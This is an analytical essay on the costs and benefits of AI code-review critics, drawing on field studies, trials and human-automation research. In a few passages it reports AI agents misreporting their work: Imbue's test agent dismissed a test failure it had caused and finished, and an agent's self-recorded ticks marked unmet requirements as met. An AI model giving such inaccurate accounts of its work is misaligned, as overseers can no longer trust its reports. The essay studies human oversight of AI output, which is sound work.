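| 341 Python projects | Someone marks the discussion resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, depending on the tool | – |
| Beko | Developers accept the comment | 73.8% | – |

The share of comments that led authors to change their code, 52.7% at OpenAI, could be higher or lower than the critic's precision, because authors may act on a wrong comment or agree with a correct one and put off the work. The rate was 53% for comments on code that people wrote and 46% for comments on code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The critic may raise more false alarms on Codex's code, or authors may be less willing to keep working on code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues treat the two rates as similar enough to suggest that the critic still works on code from its own underlying model. But the rate could stay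 just as high if the critic missed the same faults that Codex had overlooked, because it counts only the comments the critic makes.

The 16.6% comes from a much stricter test. *Human-AI Synergy* counts a suggestion as adopted only if someone changed the exact line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change was still there when the project accepted the pull request. If a developer agrees with a comment but fixes the problem another way, the suggestion can count as not adopted. On a looser measure, which counts any related change that addressed the comment, 24.5% of agents' reviews of human-written code led to a change without further discussion, compared with 47.6% of people's. That gap is smaller but still large. Developers also adopted 16.7% of agents' suggestions about defects, compared with 53.7% of people's, so the gap doesn't arise because agents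 make more suggestions about style.

Developers can mark a discussion resolved with one click, even if they disagree with the comment, so counting resolved discussions can overstate how many comments they accept. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers marked the discussion resolved or responded more favorably for 72.9% of comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from Codex. These figures can also understate acceptance. The researchers read 470 unresolved discussions and found that developers had accepted the comment in 114 of them.

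Even marking a comment resolved in good faith doesn't prove that the fault is gone. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less but returns −3 when given "-3". The programmer reformats the code, and the review site labels the comment outdated because its lines have moved. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version rejects both, but then a change to another function lets zero through again. Retesting only the reviewer's example, "-3", would miss both the incomplete fix and the relapse, because the code rejects "-3" correctly from the first fix onwards.

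Alenezi built 441 such cases with known answers. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed was wrong in almost three quarters of the checks where the fault was still there. The cases are artificial and Alenezi designed them to include these traps, so the result doesn't estimate how often this error happens on GitHub. Still, it means a team should be careful about treating a high resolution rate as a measure of how many faults were repaired.

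Acceptance of the whole pull request is an even less direct measure. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) studied pull requests written by coding agents. Projects accepted 45.2% of the 281 that only AI critics had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. For the 98 abandoned pull requests in the AI-only group, they calculated a "signal ratio", the share of comments that mentioned serious matters such as crashes, security or performance. The ratio was 30% or less in 60.2% of them.

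Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment, but their design can't show this. They didn't calculate the ratio for accepted changes, which might have been just as noisy. People may also choose to comment on changes they already want and leave the rest to the bots. The ratio depends on keywords, so a precise remark that a loop stops one step early could count as noise. Many of the changes had only a few comments, and one comment without a keyword is enough to give a ratio of zero.

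### Silence has several explanations

The reasons developers give for rejecting comments are more informative, but few give any. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues found, only 1,056 received a reply. *Human-AI Synergy* classified 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong or would break the code | 28.7% |
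| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already there | 16.4% |
| The developer said it was fixed, but no matching change appeared | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred another design or style | 10.2% |

The rest were deferred or unclear. In at least a quarter of these cases, the critic had drawn attention to something the developer thought worth fixing. Of the 470 discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, developers called the suggestion incorrect in 67 and said the code was deliberately written that way in 112. Questioning a deliberate choice can be reasonable for someone who doesn't know the project, but the reviewer still has to spend time answering or dismissing the comment.

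Whether the comments are worth having depends heavily on how one interprets the suggestions that developers left unanswered, which are the majority. If every suggestion that developers didn't adopt was wrong, precision would be 16.6%, and with the times used above for checking and false alarms, a correct suggestion would need to save 80 minutes to justify the rest. If the unanswered suggestions instead resembled the discussed ones, about 38% of all suggestions would be wrong or unnecessary, and a correct one would need to save only 14 minutes. The truth could lie between these figures, because developers may not bother to answer the worst comments and may never have read some of the good ones.

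A survey can reach people whose experiences aren't recorded in the discussions. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, received usable answers from 2,590 developers at one large software company. The table shows how many of those asked had each problem with AI comments at least half the time.

| Problem | Share of developers |
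|---|---|
| The comments missed important issues | 54% |
| They were too long or complicated | 53% |
| They nitpicked | 42% |
| They were inaccurate | 35% |
| They were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

Despite these complaints, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and only 4% thought it had made them worse. The two results are compatible because, by the formula, one good warning about a serious bug can outweigh several useless comments. But developers can't report a fault that both they and the critic missed, and they may remember a dramatic catch better than many short interruptions. Only about 9% of those invited took part, so the answers may also overrepresent people with strong views about AI review.

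### Reviewers slow down without always noticing

Almost 90% of the surveyed developers who answered a question about AI comments on pull requests said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. This work is easy to overlook because a dismissed comment leaves no change in the code.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* describes a randomised trial at Meta that tested whether AI-written patches slowed reviews down. The patches responded to comments from people, not from an AI critic. When reviewers could see the patches, changes spent 5.5% longer in review and reviewers spent about 6% longer looking at the changes. Reviews took longer when more AI suggestions appeared, even if nobody accepted or rejected them.

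In a second trial, with the patches collapsed for reviewers, review times differed by about 1% or less, which could be due to chance. Authors applied suggestions for 10.5% of comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.7% before, so the reviewers' extra checking hadn't noticeably affected how many suggestions authors used. The trial didn't measure whether that checking had stopped bad suggestions, which would be a reason to keep it.

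At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced its AI critic. The rise is hard to attribute to the critic because this was a before-and-after comparison and the results differed between projects. Closing time rose from 2 hours 48 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes in one project but fell from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes in another. It also includes the author's repairs and any waiting, so it can rise because the critic wastes time or because authors fix more real faults.

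Developers' impressions are more favourable. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% said AI made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. Yet people who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with pull requests than those who didn't. Busy reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so the comparison doesn't show that AI slows them down. But the controlled experiments give some reason to doubt developers' impressions, since Tufano and colleagues also found that checking the critic's comments cancelled out any time saved.

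### Acting on a comment can break working code

The false-alarm cost in the formula applies only to wrong comments, but correct comments can also do damage if the person or program responding to them makes a mistake. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described the simpler case of a wrong comment, in which the AI says something plausible that makes no sense, and people introduce a problem by changing the code in response.

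Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports a test in which one AI agent fixed bugs in real software, a critic reviewed the fix, and a second agent, often a weaker model, responded to the critique. No person took part. In one example, the first agent had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colour values. The critic reasonably pointed out that the fix came without tests. The second agent added tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. The agent noticed the failure, decided its changes hadn't caused it, and finished.

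To see how often this happens, Imbue took 15 solutions that already passed every test. The critic commented on 8 of them. Six of the comments asked for more tests, and two raised real or potential errors in the code. After the second agent responded, one of the 15 solutions no longer passed. With so few cases, the true rate could be below 1% or above 30%.

A critic with a veto would have blocked 8 of 15 working solutions here, although most of its comments were legitimate. Those flags are correct if the team wants tests with every change, but false if it only wants to know whether the code works.

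More detailed critiques led the weaker agent to change more code. Claude Sonnet changed 46 lines on average when it saw full explanations and 19 when it saw only summaries. Claude Opus, the stronger agent, changed 11 lines with full explanations and 9 with summaries. In the worst case, the critic had raised three modest points about a solution that passed 16 of 17 tests. With the summary, Sonnet changed four lines and the score stayed the same. With the full text, it changed 113 lines in eight files, and only 8 tests passed. Telling the agent that it could skip anything it wasn't confident about prevented the worst failures.

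Across the wider experiment, acting on reviews didn't significantly change the average test score. Some solutions improved, a few got worse, and more than 70% scored the same, sometimes after useful repairs that the tests didn't measure. Acting on a review is riskiest when the code already works, because its test score can then only stay the same or fall.

Careless repairs raise the precision a critic needs to be worth using. Suppose one repair in eight breaks something that takes two hours to put right. Each correct comment that someone acts on then saves an average of 15 minutes less. The lowest worthwhile precision rises from 12% to 13% for a serious bug, and from 38% to 60% for the small bug that saves 30 minutes when caught. A person who reads the repair before accepting it can prevent some of this damage, but checking the repair takes time on top of checking the comment.

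### What research on alarms adds

Psychologists have long studied how people use automatic warnings that are often wrong. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*..., a paper on people doing another task while an automatic aid assists them, summarises earlier findings, including those of Wickens and Dixon (2007). When an aid is more reliable than the person, the two together do better than the person alone, though worse than if the person always followed the aid. People rely on an aid less as it gets worse, but when its reliability is below about 75%, they may still rely on it when they would do better to ignore it.

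A critic can meet the paper's 75% reliability threshold even when most of its flags are wrong. The paper equates 75% reliability with a d′ of 1.35, where d′ measures how well a judge tells faulty items from sound ones, however strict the judge is. An aid that gives the right answer on 75% of faulty items and 75% of sound ones has this d′. The critic in the running example flags 70% of faulty items and 20% of sound ones, which gives it a d′ of about 1.37, just above the threshold. But because faults are rare, only 28% of its flags are correct.

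A critic below the threshold can still provide useful information, because the threshold also reflects how people behave. In the earlier calculation, the same critic helped a reviewer who gave it the right weight but harmed one who gave it three times as much. The point at which an aid becomes worse than none therefore depends on how good the reviewer is alone and how much they defer to the aid. A skilled reviewer with time to think could benefit from a critic that would harm a hurried reviewer.

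People can also neglect a very good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the aid had a d′ of 3, equivalent to being right about 93% of the time if it errs equally often in both directions. It also displayed its level of certainty. People still used it so little that they didn't perform much better than the least efficient methods of combining two judgements would predict, and they combined their judgement with the aid's less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. Making a critic more precise may therefore restore less of people's attention than OpenAI's strategy assumes.

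The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore true alarms after too many false ones. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, only 4% of developers said they mostly ignored AI comments. But one interviewee said that early versions of the company's critic had been so noisy that people would now ignore it. If this is common, a team that starts with a noisy critic and improves it later may benefit less than one that starts with the improved version.

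None of the field studies directly measures whether developers ignore more correct comments after a run of false ones. To do so, researchers would need to know which comments were correct. A low adoption rate isn't enough, because it counts both correct comments that developers wrongly ignored and bad advice they were right to ignore. For example, ignoring all of a critic's style comments may save time, but it does harm if the reviewer also starts to skip similar-looking warnings about security holes.

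Repeated warnings make this worse. Hospital prescribing software can show a doctor a drug warning that the doctor has already overridden for the same patient, and a code critic can raise the same point on every new version of a change. Suppose half of a critic's comments are correct, and the reviewer dismisses 90% of the false ones and 10% of the correct ones. Of every 100 comments, the reviewer dismisses 45 false ones and 5 correct ones. If the critic then repeats all 50, only 10% of the repeated comments are correct, which is too low to justify showing even those about serious bugs. In the survey, 28% of developers said AI comments repeated the same mistakes at least half the time, and 17% said this happened even after they had told the tool not to.

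## Which arrangements keep the critic's catches and limit its harm?

A team can limit the harm from a critic's mistakes by changing when the reviewer reads the critique, how readily the critic flags problems, and who settles disagreements. Each change loses some of the critic's catches or takes more of people's time.

### Deciding before reading the critique

If the reviewer records a verdict before reading the critique, the critic's failure to flag a problem can't make the reviewer's initial search less thorough. But the critique then helps only if the reviewer is willing to change the verdict.

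In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for three quarters of the meals. Some designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. Three others were meant to make people think harder. In these, people either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

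| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Designs that made people think | 57% | 27% |

The thinking designs protected people from some of the AI's mistakes, though people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% instead of 72%). At those rates, the thinking designs are better only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

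In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants read testimony about defendants and judge their guilt, with support from a supposed AI system either before or after their own judgement. Wrong support reduced their accuracy more when they saw it first. Such forcing doesn't always work, however. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

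Experts can be very reluctant to revise a first judgement. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis, and they changed just 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI.

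On the findings with the most reliable answers, when the AI was wrong, the radiologists who decided first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who decided first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. At these rates, deciding first would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. The differences are small and the groups were tiny, but they illustrate how reviewers lose more by ignoring a critic when the critic is better.

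Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a larger loss. In their study, 27 people solved visual puzzles and, after each answer, saw the answer of an AI that they were told was right about 76% of the time. People's accuracy rose from 37% to 50%, still well below the AI's stated accuracy, so they rejected a lot of good advice. Their odds of switching to the AI's conflicting answer fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale.

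Doctors in a randomised trial were more willing to revise. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on both. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it after answering, and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The 3-point gap could be due to chance. Doctors who answered first improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after consulting the AI, and lowered it in 12. Even so, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on this part than those who answered first.

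The AI in the trial was also more likely to list a doctor's diagnoses if it had already seen them. When the doctor's answers were already in the conversation, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When it hadn't seen any answers, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. A team that wants an independent critique should therefore run the critic without showing it the reviewer's verdict.

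The extra time seems modest. Fogliato and colleagues found almost none (an average of 191 seconds per image instead of 189), though times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. In the doctors' trial, answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, which could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds once the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. These are increases of about 9% and 15% over the AI-first cases, which took about ten and a half minutes.

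People may dislike deciding first more than the added minutes would suggest. Radiologists who decided first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who did not. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested eight specialists who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. Using the AI as a check after manual scoring gave more accurate counts than using it from the start, but it took longer, and most specialists preferred help from the start.

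### How readily the critic should flag

Developers can usually make a critic stricter or more lenient, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT's length bonus. If the critic has a veto and its errors are independent of the reviewer's, moving to a more lenient setting pays as long as

rise in detection rate ÷ rise in false-flag rate > (1 − b)/b × (1 − r)/(1 − R) × (cost of a false block ÷ cost of a miss)

Here b is the base rate, and R and r are the reviewer's detection and false-flag rates. The first two factors on the right give the number of sound items per faulty item among those the reviewer passes. In the running example, the reviewer passes 855 sound items and 40 faulty ones, or 21.4 sound items per faulty item. Each extra percentage point of false flags must therefore add at least 4.3 points of detection if a miss is as bad as 5 false blocks, but only 0.43 points if a miss is as bad as 50.

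The critic in the example catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 20% of sound items. If its evidence follows the normal distributions used earlier, the same critic could also be set to catch 35% of faults and wrongly flag 4% of sound items, or to catch 90% and wrongly flag 48%. Those are the best settings for the two costs. The last two columns show how much the veto gains or loses compared with the reviewer alone, measured in false blocks.

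| Setting (detection / false flags) | Extra faults caught | Extra false blocks | Net gain if a miss costs 5 | Net gain if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (35% / 4%) | 14 | 35 | +36 | +669 |
| Middle (70% / 20%) | 28 | 171 | −31 | +1,229 |
| Lenient (90% / 48%) | 36 | 407 | −226 | +1,401 |

For routine work, where one miss is as bad as 5 false blocks, the veto does harm at the middle setting but helps at the strict one. A team that tried only the middle setting might therefore reject a useful critic. For high-stakes work, the strict setting achieves less than half of the possible gain.

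If faults are rarer in high-stakes work, the critic may not need to flag more readily than it does for routine work. At a base rate of 1%, the reviewer passes about 235 sound items for every faulty one. Even if a miss is as bad as 50 false blocks, the best setting then catches about 33% of faults and wrongly flags 3.5% of sound items, almost the same as for the routine work. For each kind of work, the team should estimate both how often it is faulty and how much harm a fault would do.

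If the reviewer checks each flag, a false one may take five minutes to dismiss instead of blocking an item. Under the formula, the critic should then flag items much more readily, but only while the reviewer keeps checking carefully.

### Ranking, capping and checking the comments

The threshold determines which items the critic flags, but the team must also choose which comments to show. Ranking them by severity alone can put alarming guesses at the top. As before, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a warning of a serious bug has a 10% chance of being right and would save 120 minutes, showing it loses 2 minutes on average. A warning of a small bug with an 80% chance of being right and 30 minutes to save gains 17. Ranking by expected value puts the small bug first and hides the other warning, as long as the critic's probabilities are roughly right.

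A cap on the number of comments limits reading time, but the limit is the same for good and bad work. With a cap of three, the critic can report at most half of the serious faults in a change that has six, yet it can still make three poor comments on a sound change. A cap therefore works better when combined with a minimum value for each comment. The critic should also review the change again after the author has fixed the first three problems, since there may be others.

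The team can also have a second model check the critic's flags before a person sees them. Suppose the second model dismisses 60% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones (both figures are invented).

| | Correct flags | False flags | Time to check at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 70 | 180 | 21 hours |
| After the second model's check | 63 | 72 | 11 hours |
| Stricter critic, no second model | 48 | 72 | 10 hours |

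The last row is the fair comparison, because the team could also have cut the false flags to 72 by making the first critic stricter. The second model is worth using here because it loses only 7 correct flags, while the stricter setting loses 22. Another run of the same model may do much worse, since it will tend to repeat the first run's errors. The loss also depends on which correct flags the second model dismisses. If all 7 mark faults that the reviewer would have missed, the critic's useful catches fall from 28 to 21.

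### Sending disagreements to a second person

In the running example, giving the critic a veto blocks 216 sound items. Letting the reviewer rule on the critic's flags instead reduces that number to 79 and still catches 82 faults, but this assumes that the reviewer upholds most of the correct flags. A reviewer as reluctant as the veterinary radiologists, who changed their judgment in 5% of disagreements, would add only one or two catches to the original 60.

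A second person has no earlier verdict to defend. In the example, the reviewer and the critic disagree on 253 of the 1,000 items:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer flags | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Only the critic flags | 28 | 171 | 199 |
| Escalated | 46 | 207 | 253 |

If the second person is as accurate as the first, makes independent errors, and judges each item without seeing the earlier opinions, they will stop about 28 of the 46 faulty items and 10 of the 207 sound ones. The reviewer and the critic agreed to stop another 42 faulty items and 9 sound ones. The team could instead stop every item the reviewer flagged and escalate only the 199 that the critic alone flagged.

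| | Faults caught | False blocks | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| Second person settles every disagreement | 70 | 19 | 253 |
| Second person settles only the critic's extra flags | 77 | 54 | 199 |

Having a second person settle every disagreement between the reviewer and the critic reduces both kinds of error, which neither fixed rule for combining their two judgments can do. At ten minutes per item, this adds 42 hours of reading. If a false block wastes an hour, the arrangement is better than the reviewer alone when a miss wastes more than about 1.7 hours. If a miss wastes more than about 3.5 hours, the team does better if the second person can't overturn the reviewer's flags, because overturning them loses 7 catches.

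These results overstate how well the second person would do, because that person has to judge many faults that the first reviewer missed. With the mix of easy and hard faults described earlier, having the second person settle every disagreement would catch 63 faults instead of 70, and having them settle only the critic's extra flags would catch 69 instead of 77.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh et al., 2026) applied this arrangement to 6,904 retinal photographs. An AI and one specialist judged each photograph separately, and a second specialist settled any disagreement. This required 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph (one plus the disagreement rate), compared with 2.00 to 2.10 for the usual arrangement, in which two specialists read each photograph and a third settles disagreements.

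For two diseases, the results did not differ significantly from those of the all-human arrangement. For age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, the specialists alone caught 84.5% of the diseased images. With the AI, the figure was 84.2%, 91.6% or 95.0%, depending on which two specialists took part. False alarms rose from almost none to at most 2.2%.

The specialists corrected the AI's false flags much more often than its misses. For macular degeneration, they corrected 64% to 94% of the false flags but only 3% to 30% of the misses. Majority voting makes this likely even when everyone is equally careful. Both people must approve an item to cancel a false flag, and both must flag it to make up for a miss. In the running example, they would cancel 90% of the critic's false flags (0.95 × 0.95) but make up for only 36% of its misses (0.6 × 0.6). A critic in this role should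 therefore flag readily. When the researchers raised the AI's target detection rate for macular degeneration from 95% to 99.5%, one group caught about 82 more diseased images and raised about 143 more false alarms.

Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI. The researchers combined judgements that the specialists had recorded earlier, so none of the specialists knew they were settling a dispute. A real arbitrator would know, and might look harder or be swayed by one side. The same specialists' judgements also helped to set the correct answers, which probably makes the all-human arrangement look better than it is.

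### When the critic is more accurate than the reviewer

The reviewer has been worth having in every arrangement so far. Now suppose the critic is better than the reviewer on both counts, catching 80% of faults and wrongly flagging 4% of sound items. Acting alone, it catches 80 faults and blocks 36 sound items. If a reviewer then reads the 884 items it passes and can block them too, the pair catches 12 more faults and blocks 43 more sound items. The reading takes 147 hours, and adding the reviewer saves time overall only if a miss wastes more than about 16 hours. If the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the critic and catches only 6 more, that threshold rises to 32 hours.

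A reviewer who has the final say over the critic's flags can also lower the detection rate. Wrongly dismissing 15% of the correct flags loses 12 catches, which cancels the gain.

Experiments suggest that such losses are common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

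The pair outperformed both the people and the AI when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). One of the experiments showed both patterns. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in the advisory arrangement.

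The pattern has continued with newer models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, pairs did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Pairs did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though other differences between the experiments might explain this.

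Both averages combine very different tasks and measures, from accuracy to speed, and individual results varied widely, so they don't show that a particular code reviewer should leave the decision to the critic. They do mean that when the critic is strong, it isn't enough for the pair to beat the reviewer alone. Unless law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, the team should also compare the pair with the critic alone.

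### A fixed rule can do worse than either party

Even a sensible rule, such as following whichever party is more confident, can be less accurate than both parties. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this in a model where each party gives a probability that an item is faulty. The probabilities are calibrated, so of all the items to which a party gives 80%, exactly 80% are faulty. A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a yes or no, and all errors count equally. In this model, any rule that is never less accurate than the less accurate party, whatever the set of items, must essentially always follow the same party.

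A small invented example shows how a reasonable rule fails.

| Reviewer's probability of a fault | Critic's probability of a fault | Items | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Suppose the reviewer and the critic are both calibrated. The reviewer gives 50 items an 80% chance of being faulty, and 40 of them are. The reviewer gives another 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of them are faulty. The critic also gives 80% to 50 of the items and 40% to the rest, with the same numbers faulty. If each flags the items it considers more likely faulty than not, each judges 70 of the 100 correctly. Following the more confident party means flagging all 20 items on which they disagree, but all 20 are sound, so this rule judges only 60 correctly. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result, as does flagging every item that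 either party flags. Flagging only the items that both flag gets 80 right, but if "faulty" and "sound" are swapped throughout the example, that rule gets only 60 right.

The theorem has an exception for when a calibrated party is certain. If that party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, no other opinion could change the answer, so following it is always safe. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because the party may be wrong in the very cases where the other disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the main decision and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes. In code review, a critic comes close to certainty if it supplies an input that crashes the program and the reviewer can run the program to confirm the crash.

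This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't mean that combining judgements usually fails. Peng and colleagues also explain how successful methods avoid this failure. Some rely on independent errors, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. Others learn from past cases which party tends to be right when they disagree. In the example, a team that knew all the disputed items were sound would approve them and get 80 items right. Google DeepMind's method of sending people only the sentences on which its AI was unsure worked because the researchers had data on how accurate people and the AI were on those sentences. To learn the same about a critic, a team needs the person's and the critic's separate verdicts on the same items, along with the correct answers.

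### Explaining the work better

A team can also try to make the AI's work easier to check, which sometimes helps a great deal. Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, chosen so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI. The study had no group without AI, so those people might also have beaten it unaided. On the visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Perhaps a written argument is easier to check step by step than a description of a pattern.

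*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also found that a better display raised confidence more than accuracy. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an AI agent that searched the web had answered questions correctly. They saw the agent's ordinary record of its steps for every question. For half of the questions, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

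Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. With the new display, people who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, all these estimates are very uncertain, and the display could have improved or reduced accuracy.

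One possible cause of the false confidence is the green ticks beside the requirements that the agent had supposedly met. The ticks came from the agent's own record, so a step that the agent wrongly recorded as done still got a tick. A critic that lists the checks a piece of work has passed could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

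## How can one find out whether a particular critic helps?

A team can find out whether a critic helps by running a randomised trial. Reviewers judge some items with the critique and others without it, and the team compares how many faulty items they approve and how many sound ones they reject in each case. Makers of medical software do much the same. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes studies in which several clinicians interpret a set of images, because software meant to assist clinicians has to work when they use it.

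Published scores for code critics can't replace such a trial, because they mostly grade the critique and not the reviewer's decision. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, examined 99 papers and found that datasets vary widely and give little insight into which review skills they measure. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, add that companies' own benchmarks consistently rank the company's tool first. (Two of the paper's own authors work for companies whose tools it ranks.)

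### Setting up the trial

The team first needs test items that it knows to be faulty or sound. The best faulty items are past changes in which someone later found a fault, restored to their state at review, as in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. For sound items, the team can use changes that have run without trouble for a long time and that a careful second reader has checked. The items should also be similar in size to the team's usual changes. Zhang and colleagues found that AI review tools raised 60% of the issues that developers later fixed in changes of up to 50 lines, but only 26% in changes of 1,000 lines or more.

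Before the trial, the team runs the critic on every item and stores the critiques. The team then randomly assigns each item to review with or without its critique. Ideally, two people review each item, one with the critique and one without, so that both groups face equally hard items. Whoever scores the verdicts shouldn't know which reviewers had the critique.

The share of faulty items in a trial should be realistic, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports that mammogram readers missed some cancers when 1% of cases had cancer but found the same cancers when 50% did. If half the items in a trial are faulty, reviewers may search harder than they do at work and be less inclined to trust a critique that reports nothing. The trial could then fail to show the critic's main harm, which is that reviewers overlook faults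 it doesn't report.

Testing with a realistic base rate of faulty items takes a lot of time, because reviewers spend most of it on sound items. A team might compromise by making a quarter of the items faulty and not telling reviewers the share. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, readers knew that the set contained extra cancers but not how many. The team should still use its real base rate when calculating the total harm from misses and false blocks.

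### What to record

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Verdicts without the critique | The reviewers' own detection and false-flag rates |
| The critic's flags on every item | Its own rates, and its detection rate on faults the reviewers missed |
| Verdicts with the critique | The detection and false-flag rates of the pair |
| Whether the critic named the real fault, flagged only something else, or reported nothing | Where gains and losses come from |
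| Minutes per item, including time spent on false flags | The cost of review time |
| Severity of each fault | Whether minor catches hide the loss of serious ones |

The team should also record whether the reviewer named the real fault. A reviewer may reject a faulty item for an invented reason, and the author may then change the wrong thing.

Suppose each group reviews 100 faulty and 900 sound items. On its own, the critic flags 82 of the faulty items and 45 of the sound ones. Unaided reviewers flag 60 and 45, so the critic looks clearly better than they are. The trial gives these invented results:

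| | Items | Stopped without critique | Stopped with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, critic names the fault | 70 | 50 | 54 |
| Faulty, critic flags only something else | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Faulty, critic reports nothing | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| **All faulty items** | 100 | 60 | 58 |
| Sound, critic flags them | 45 | 5 | 21 |
| Sound, critic reports nothing | 855 | 40 | 30 |
| **All sound items** | 900 | 45 | 51 |

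With the critique, reviewers missed two more faults and blocked six more sound items than they did without it, so the critic failed the test. The critic flagged 20 of the 40 faults that unaided reviewers missed, so reviewers would have caught 80 faults if they had accepted every correct flag and searched as well as before. Instead, they caught only four more of the flagged faults and six fewer of the others.

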